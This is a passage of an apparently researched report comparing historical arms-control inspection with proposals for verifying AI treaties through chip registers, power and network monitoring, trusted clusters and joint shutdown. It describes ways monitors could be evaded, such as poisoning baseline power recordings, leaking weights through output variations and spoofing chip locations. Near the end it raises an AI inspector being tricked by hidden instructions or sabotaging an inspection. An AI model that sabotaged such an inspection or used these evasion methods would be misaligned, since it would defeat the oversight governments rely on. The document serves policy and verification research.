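| Value that each 10 points of detection adds to an attack | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection needed to deter cheating | 22% | 22% | 63% |
| Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | 35% | 18% | 15% |
| Is an agreement possible? | Yes | No | No |

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, even over a weapon that could decide a war. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would get no more of a head start than it would have had without a treaty, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

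The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when a state keeps other secrets at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors would visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants to check the first ban, but could need access to any military base that tests explosives to check the second.

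Some arms treaties need no inspectors. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused to admit inspectors, largely because it was so poorly armed. The head of its navy feared that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

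### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and the talks failed. Coe and Vaynman think the similar SALT negotiations succeeded eight years later because satellites had improved. The 1972 agreements relied on "national technical means", a state's own monitoring tools, and each side promised not to hide its launchers from the other's satellites.

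Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarine launch tubes but not its warheads, which the agreements did not cover. A joint commission gave each government a chance to explain anything that looked odd before the other made an accusation. In 1973 American officials asked about some unfamiliar Soviet silos, and the Soviet side answered that they were for launch control. The Soviet side complained in turn about shelters that American crews had put up over American silos.

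Satellites could not adequately verify the next agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and many of these travelled on trucks that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held stealth and radar technology.

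After talks resumed in 1985, both sides changed their minds about the danger of inspection. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had just come to power, and Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can open the way to arms control. The Americans asked for much less than before. Inspectors would permanently monitor only one missile factory in each country, using a sensor at the gate to check whether departing missiles were of a banned type.

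The Soviet Union made this harder by keeping a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside as the banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening the canister.

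By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspectors' right of access ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues cite another treaty, Open Skies, as a model for AI. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists both treaties among those that governments had abandoned before Russia stopped taking part in New START.

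### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, also limited warheads. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 of them on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design.

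The quota was small, but random checks can deter cheating without being exhaustive. Suppose a state had put extra warheads on one missile in ten. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by 2020, when the pandemic halted the inspections.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, according to *FACTBOX* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He also accused the West of helping Ukraine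 attack Russian bomber bases, the kind of site American inspectors would have visited. The next month Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, according to Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023).

The treaty's inspection rules had not changed since 2010. But Russia now expected an enemy to use what inspectors learned, so access it had accepted for a decade no longer seemed safe. Both governments said they would still keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections the US State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

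New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while they negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wanted an agreement that included China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

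Some Americans soon called for more weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) recommends a force able to deliver roughly 2,400 deployed warheads. Minuteman III missiles normally carry a single warhead, but in March the US Air Force tested one with two re-entry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads in total, so both could quickly deploy more. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), fears that each will do so because it expects the other to.

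On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and also held a three-way meeting with Putin. The three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with a promise to announce missile launches in advance, which would require no inspectors.

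### Nuclear material and what Iraq hid

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to make them. Its inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the owner's records, and use seals and cameras between visits.

The agency plans this work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, with less time allowed for material that a country could turn into a bomb more quickly.

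| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

By this measure, the uranium enriched to 60% that inspectors can no longer locate in Iran contains about ten significant quantities. The system works best for solid items such as fuel rods, which inspectors can count. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in liquids and powders. A 1% measurement error there would be 80 kg, also ten significant quantities, so inspectors have to rely on cameras and other checks too.

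A worse weakness came to light in 1991. Inspectors had no practical way to look for activities that Iraq hadn't declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site and built a secret plant elsewhere. Much of the enrichment work used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely given up, so foreign analysts weren't expecting them.

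After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm and gave inspectors far greater powers. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away calutron parts. In September another team found documents about the weapons programme and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

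The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which is now in force in more than 140 countries. Countries that accept it must report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. A few particles can reveal undeclared enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary, and a country planning to cheat has good reason to decline it.

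Even strong inspection agreements usually exclude military secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 agreement with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran would probably have rejected stricter terms, because visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack.

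### How the chemical weapons ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 members. Each must declare its stockpiles and weapons factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Members must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, because industry uses many of the ingredients of these weapons.

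The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists. The first covers those with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Routine inspections become less frequent from the first list to the third.

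Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so neither the accused country nor a powerful ally can veto it alone.

The negotiators addressed the trade-off between transparency and security with "managed access". The host may cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking for listed chemicals, so that samples don't reveal unrelated formulas. It may also limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

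No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The accused might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The power to inspect may have discouraged some cheating, though nobody can measure how much, and members' reluctance to use it probably makes it a weaker deterrent.

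The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American, and inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last rocket in Kentucky in July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline.

Inspectors could not be sure that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared everything. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone tried to kill a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The convention's lists did not yet include the Novichok agents, and routine inspections would be unlikely to find the source of the small amount an assassin needs.

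Syria hid much more. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation had removed them by the following June. But the government repeatedly revised its declaration as inspectors found traces of agents it hadn't mentioned, and investigators concluded that it used sarin again in 2017. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the programme.

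The threat of force brought Syria into the treaty, which gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that exposure to attack can make a government accept inspectors. It also rid the country of most of its chemical weapons, but it did not make the government honest about the rest.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members are supposed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that are submitted. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's founders, ran a secret biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years under these rules.

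In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in days and then clean its equipment. They also argued that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, visits would have endangered the inspected country's security without assuring others that it was complying.

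In an earlier experiment with visits, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to inspect each other's biological sites, including civilian ones. Russian visitors to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer claimed to have seen signs of weapons work, and Western visitors to Russian sites left still suspicious. The visits ended within a few years. When the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, a visit can leave both sides more suspicious than before.

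### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The most intrusive search for biological weapons took place in Iraq, where the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) also looked for chemical weapons and missiles. Its inspectors traced tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium that Iraq couldn't account for, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted growing biological agents. It didn't admit putting them into weapons until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of most of Iraq's biological programme to the defection, but UNSCOM deserves some of the credit.

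During the same years, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications.

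The inspectors' legitimate work took them to the places where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he also lived in them. The Special Security Organisation was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for protecting him. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the latest request for access would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites important to his security.

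Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included Saddam's security services. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years, until the Security Council threatened serious consequences in late 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

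Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Saddam could have let inspectors go anywhere, and there would have been no war. This may be too confident, since Iraq had weapons work to hide until 1995 and some American leaders wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found. But the case shows that inspectors can help to disarm a country without convincing other governments that it has disarmed. The spying contributed to that failure because it gave Iraq a reason to restrict inspectors even when it had no weapons work left to hide.

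The UN replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a body that paid its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. A neutral inspectorate would in principle remove the trade-off, since it could report only whether a state had complied. This works only if each side believes that the inspectors will report cheating and that its rival's spies haven't infiltrated the inspectorate.

### When inspection worked

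The successful agreements limited large objects that people could count, such as battleships, silos and missile canisters. An extra or missing one is easy to notice. Inspectors did worse with powders and liquids, and worst with knowledge, so a country that has destroyed every declared weapon can still make a new poison.

Inspectors also needed to know where to go. They missed Iraq's calutrons and Syria's undeclared sites because routine inspections covered only what each government had declared. The INF Treaty avoided much of this problem because few factories could make the missiles. An inspection system for something that can be made anywhere has to depend on spies or defectors to identify the sites.

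Inspection was also easier when cheating took a long time. A navy could not finish a battleship before its rivals found out, so those rivals could tolerate some uncertainty. In the worked example, doubling the speed of cheating nearly tripled the share of attempts that inspectors had to catch. The IAEA allows a year to detect missing low-enriched uranium but only a month for plutonium, because plutonium can be made into a weapon sooner.

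Katzke and Futerman claim that verification has succeeded where inspectors could tell the military technology from civilian work and where it wasn't part of the wider economy. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the underlying dilemma, which is that states want to restrain a weapon without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology. The chemical ban is a partial exception to Katzke and Futerman's rule, since its inspectors work in ordinary factories. But nearly all the tonnage they verified was in military depots, and their record in the wider industry is much harder to judge.

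The chemical ban also had the advantage that, by the 1990s, the superpowers no longer had much use for the weapons. Gas is unreliable in wind, troops can protect themselves against it, and a nuclear power can make stronger threats. In 1985, years before the treaty existed, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. The INF missiles are the best example of a state giving up weapons it still had use for. The SS-20 was modern and Moscow still gave it up, though in exchange for the removal of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

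Large data centres meet the second of these conditions fairly well, and chips can be counted. But breakout could be much faster than it was for battleships, and governments expect advanced AI to become more valuable every year. An AI treaty would require them to accept inspection of a technology they want more of, which the great powers refused to do for aircraft in the 1930s.

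## Can limits on AI be checked without exposing secrets?

Arms inspectors have done best with objects they could count, and a treaty on AI could begin by counting chips. But a count would not show whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector who went inside to check would be close to the most valuable secrets in the building, the model weights. A large model's weights may take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Engineers are therefore looking for ways to check whether a data centre follows the rules while revealing as little else as possible.

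### What inspectors would have to establish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues assume that each state first declares its large groups of chips and what it does with them. The other side must then check that the declared chips did the declared work, that this work was within the rules, that those chips did nothing else, and that there are no large groups of undeclared chips.

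A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors could expose 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state would hide a data centre.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Many of their methods depend on samples and estimates, so a small violation would fall within the margin of error.

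Earlier surveys, such as a 2024 one by Akash Wasil and colleagues, dealt largely with ways to find computers, including satellites, power records, inspections and whistleblowers. More recently, researchers have also looked for ways to tell what the computers are doing.

### Tracing chips and finding buildings

AI chips are easiest to track from the factory because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could keep a register of every AI chip from manufacture to destruction and check random samples in person. The register would show who owned the chips and where they were without revealing anything about the models on them.

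Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Using those figures, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each. Governments could probably reduce that number because they have customs and tax records that Epoch lacks.

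In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could start a simple register of chips immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras to make sure none were removed. Later, the chips could report their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. This would reveal only a rough location, and an owner who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies could make it seem to be somewhere else.

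Satellite images can help find large data centres, but small ones are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 10,000 H100s looks odd on the small building that houses them. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

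If the host country agreed, inspectors could also look for data centres in electricity companies' records. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, though so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. There are roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Satellites and power records are available now and reveal little beyond what a rival could learn anyway. But a state could hide its chips from them by putting the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but they rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

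### Inspectors on site

Inspectors would still have to go inside AI facilities. They could compare a new data centre with its plans to make sure it had no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They could also be based on site full-time. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies in the same way.

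An inspector can see whether a chip is present and switched on, but not what it is computing. Visits could also help a rival plan sabotage. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But neither could have stolen the other's missiles by visiting a base, whereas someone inside a data centre might copy a model or plant malware.

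Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Countries that could not wait for better tools would therefore have to expose more secrets.

### Measuring electricity

The current a chip draws is one clue to what it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used this current to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to the detector. Gargiulo then disguised the training in four ways. For three of the disguises, a hardened detector still caught the training at least 99% of the time, even though the disguise was new to it.

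In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded permitted work on one Nvidia chip and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a detector to recognise training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

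These results are impressive for one chip running a small model, but a large data centre would be harder to check. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at the same time, which a large training run would probably cause.

The operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings could make the monitor completely miss one type of hidden training without raising more false alarms. He did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector.

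A single power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. It could detect power use rising and falling about once a second as thousands of chips train together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes tests of eight ways to hide this pattern and concludes that evasion is expensive, though a state seeking superintelligence might accept the expense.

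Chips also record their own activity without new sensors. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the chips would need special protection to stop an owner from falsifying those records.

### Watching the network

Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device on the incoming and outgoing cables that would compute hashes of the data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but cannot be turned back into it. The inspecting side would receive only the hashes.

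The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and ask the owner to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The owner could not substitute harmless data, because the hashes would no longer match. If 0.1% of the records were false, a random check of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were.

Each side could watch the device through optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had made. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on such trust because an April 2026 survey found no single way to rule out tampering while a chip is being made.

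The design makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. An owner could also hide data in small variations in an AI's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the AI's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few engineers' salaries for several months, plus a smaller amount for parts, but nobody has yet tested the full setup.

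Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction that would slow the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could send text to customers but could not exchange the much larger flow of data with other groups that big training runs usually need. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Existing technology would probably need only minor changes, though developers could try to find training methods that need less communication between chips.

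### Repeating part of the work

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's claims about a training run. The developer would save copies of the model as it trained. Inspectors would choose a random interval, start from the earlier copy, and repeat the training with the declared code and data. If the result roughly matched the later copy, the record would probably be genuine. A developer might still be able to invent records that passed, and researchers are working on tests to detect such fakes.

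This check requires a computer with access to the developer's most sensitive secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and run the chips, while the developer would control what information left the room, ideally only a verdict on whether the limits had been kept. In 2025, the two sides would still have had to build such a cluster from scratch.

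Repeating the declared work cannot reveal work that a developer didn't declare. Inspectors would use power sensors to estimate the total work the chips had done and compare it with the declarations. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 96% of them. At typical training speeds, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in the remaining 4%. A developer that hid this much work every month would exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty in the third month.

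Mathematical proofs could reduce the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares such proofs with other methods. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the hardware, but producing one takes a lot of computing power. Repeating samples of the computation takes much less but gives only statistical confidence.

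### Guarantees inside the hardware

Chips could also produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. This would combine "secure boot", which is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved basic software, with Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps hidden from the other. Baker and colleagues think this approach would give the clearest view of a chip's activity. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

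These features are not yet secure enough to rely on against a government. In 2024, Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Software updates often can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The Chinese government would also have reason to distrust a guarantee built into an American chip.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put monitoring in a secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicated with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

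In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Research funding was small for such an ambitious project. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware mechanisms.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and AI inspectors

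A forbidden AI project would probably need many people, and some of them may report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview employees, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and compare their accounts.

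Governments could start using these methods quickly. Employees might reveal other secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on what inspectors could ask. A cheating state would use a small, carefully chosen team. If each insider independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 78% with 300 insiders but only 14% with 30. AI that replaces researchers would therefore make secret projects less likely to be reported.

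AI could also do some of the inspecting, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested. Scher describes an AI that would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Unlike a human auditor's memory, the AI's memory of everything else could be erased afterwards. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would keep a list of approved methods, which would give the AI a definite standard for checking the code.

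A yes-or-no answer from an inspection carries very little information. A thousand such answers amount to 1,000 bits, while a terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits. The answers might still confirm a rival's guess about a valuable method, so the inspected company would want to know the questions beforehand.

The two sides would also have to trust the AI inspector. A company might trick it with misleading instructions hidden in the code, or not show it everything. The AI might also sabotage the inspection. Programmers already use AI to look for bugs, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when AI will be reliable enough to inspect an adversary.

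### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Training typically achieves about 40% of that speed, so the cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

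There is no reliable estimate of how quickly a rival would find such a cluster. The larger one would probably be easier to find while under construction, but construction might not take long. In 2024, Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. If inspectors took one month, the IAEA's goal for detecting missing plutonium, they would find the 100,000-chip cluster just as it finished and the smaller one about 260 days before it finished.

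Better algorithms shorten these times. If they keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the same clusters could much sooner match a model trained today with 10^26 operations.

| Hidden chips | What outsiders might notice | Time needed today | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power supply and cooling plant | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
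| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unless the owner disguises it | 290 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like a supermarket's | 8 years | 11 months | 36 days |

If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance each month of finding the 10,000-chip cluster, today they would have about a 63% chance of finding it before it finished its work. In two years the chance would be about 11%. In four years it would be about 1%, and a cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could do the same work in little more than a month.

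Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as AI needs less computing power. They add that if a register captured every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. A thorough search at the start would therefore be very valuable, because hidden chips become more dangerous every year the treaty lasts.

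### Ways around the limits

A developer trying to evade the limits could divide its chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a large model together over a network, which is one reason they would track chips instead of buildings. Baker and colleagues concede that monitoring AI chips would fail if developers could train powerful models on thousands of ordinary home computers, but they argue that such a network would need many accomplices, some of whom might reveal it. That risk would be a bigger problem for a criminal group than for a government with loyal staff and its own computers.

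Research can be even harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. But he argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers would eventually need bigger and more visible tests. Probably only tens of thousands of people could contribute much, and most would stop if the work became a crime.

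Scher guesses that a ban on research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithms then improved at a tenth of their present pace, the 10,000-chip cluster would still need about 190 days four years later, instead of four days. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could therefore give inspectors more time, at least until AI could do the research with few people.

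A limit on running finished models would be harder to check than a limit on training. Most of the power tests count running finished models as legitimate work, so they could miss much of an intelligence recursion. Inspectors would have to know where every copy was and what it was working on. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centres. Scher also considers having inspectors monitor what the models produce, or restricting chips to approved models. Monitoring would expose private customers as well as research, and a small group of models could probably escape notice.

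Many of these tools also do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they examined would need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Fitting a sensor to every AI chip would also mean making and installing millions of sensors. The experiments of 2026 are progress, but a good result on one chip is a long way from a system that the US government would trust in a Chinese data centre.

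### AI and the trade-off between transparency and security

A count of chips looks promising by the test that Coe and Vaynman apply to arms treaties. It reveals where large data centres are, but a rival could find most of them by satellite, and it shows roughly what each side could do. A limit on the size of training runs is harder to check but may become workable, since meters and trusted clusters could check it without revealing a model's weights to anyone.

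Limits on research and on the use of finished models are the hardest to check without exposing secrets, because inspectors would need to examine the methods that a rival would want to steal. Monitoring devices could also be used to attack, since equipment on every network cable or beside every chip would be an ideal place to hide malware. This risk would be greater between states already preparing to sabotage each other.

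Limits on AI are easier to check than limits on missiles in one respect. A computer can analyse secret data and release only a verdict, so inspectors do not always have to see what they are checking. The neutron detector used to tell Soviet missiles apart worked in a similar way, but only for one narrow question. Trusted clusters might let inspectors check many more things this way.

But Fujimoto and Benz observe that arms inspectors relied on physical measurements that independent experts could check against objective standards, and that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will be harmful. Power sensors give inspectors a physical measurement of chip activity, but not of how dangerous the resulting model is. A treaty would have to use a rough substitute for danger, such as the number of operations in a training run, which would become less accurate as algorithms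 improved.

Governments that wanted an agreement within a year would probably have to choose rules that people could check by counting and looking, such as a cap on the number of chips or an order to keep some data centres switched off. Such rules would also stop a lot of harmless work. More precise rules would allow more of that work to continue, but governments would have to wait for instruments that both sides trusted.

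## Would a jointly agreed shutdown hold?

An order to keep data centres switched off would be a simple form of joint shutdown. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches but doesn't design one. The closest it comes is in a passage on smuggling, where Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips might need regular authorisation to keep working, much as an owner can deactivate a lost iPhone. The company supplying the computing power would grant the authorisation. For a joint off-switch, rival governments would have to share that control, and other writers have suggested several ways to do so.

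### How projects would stop

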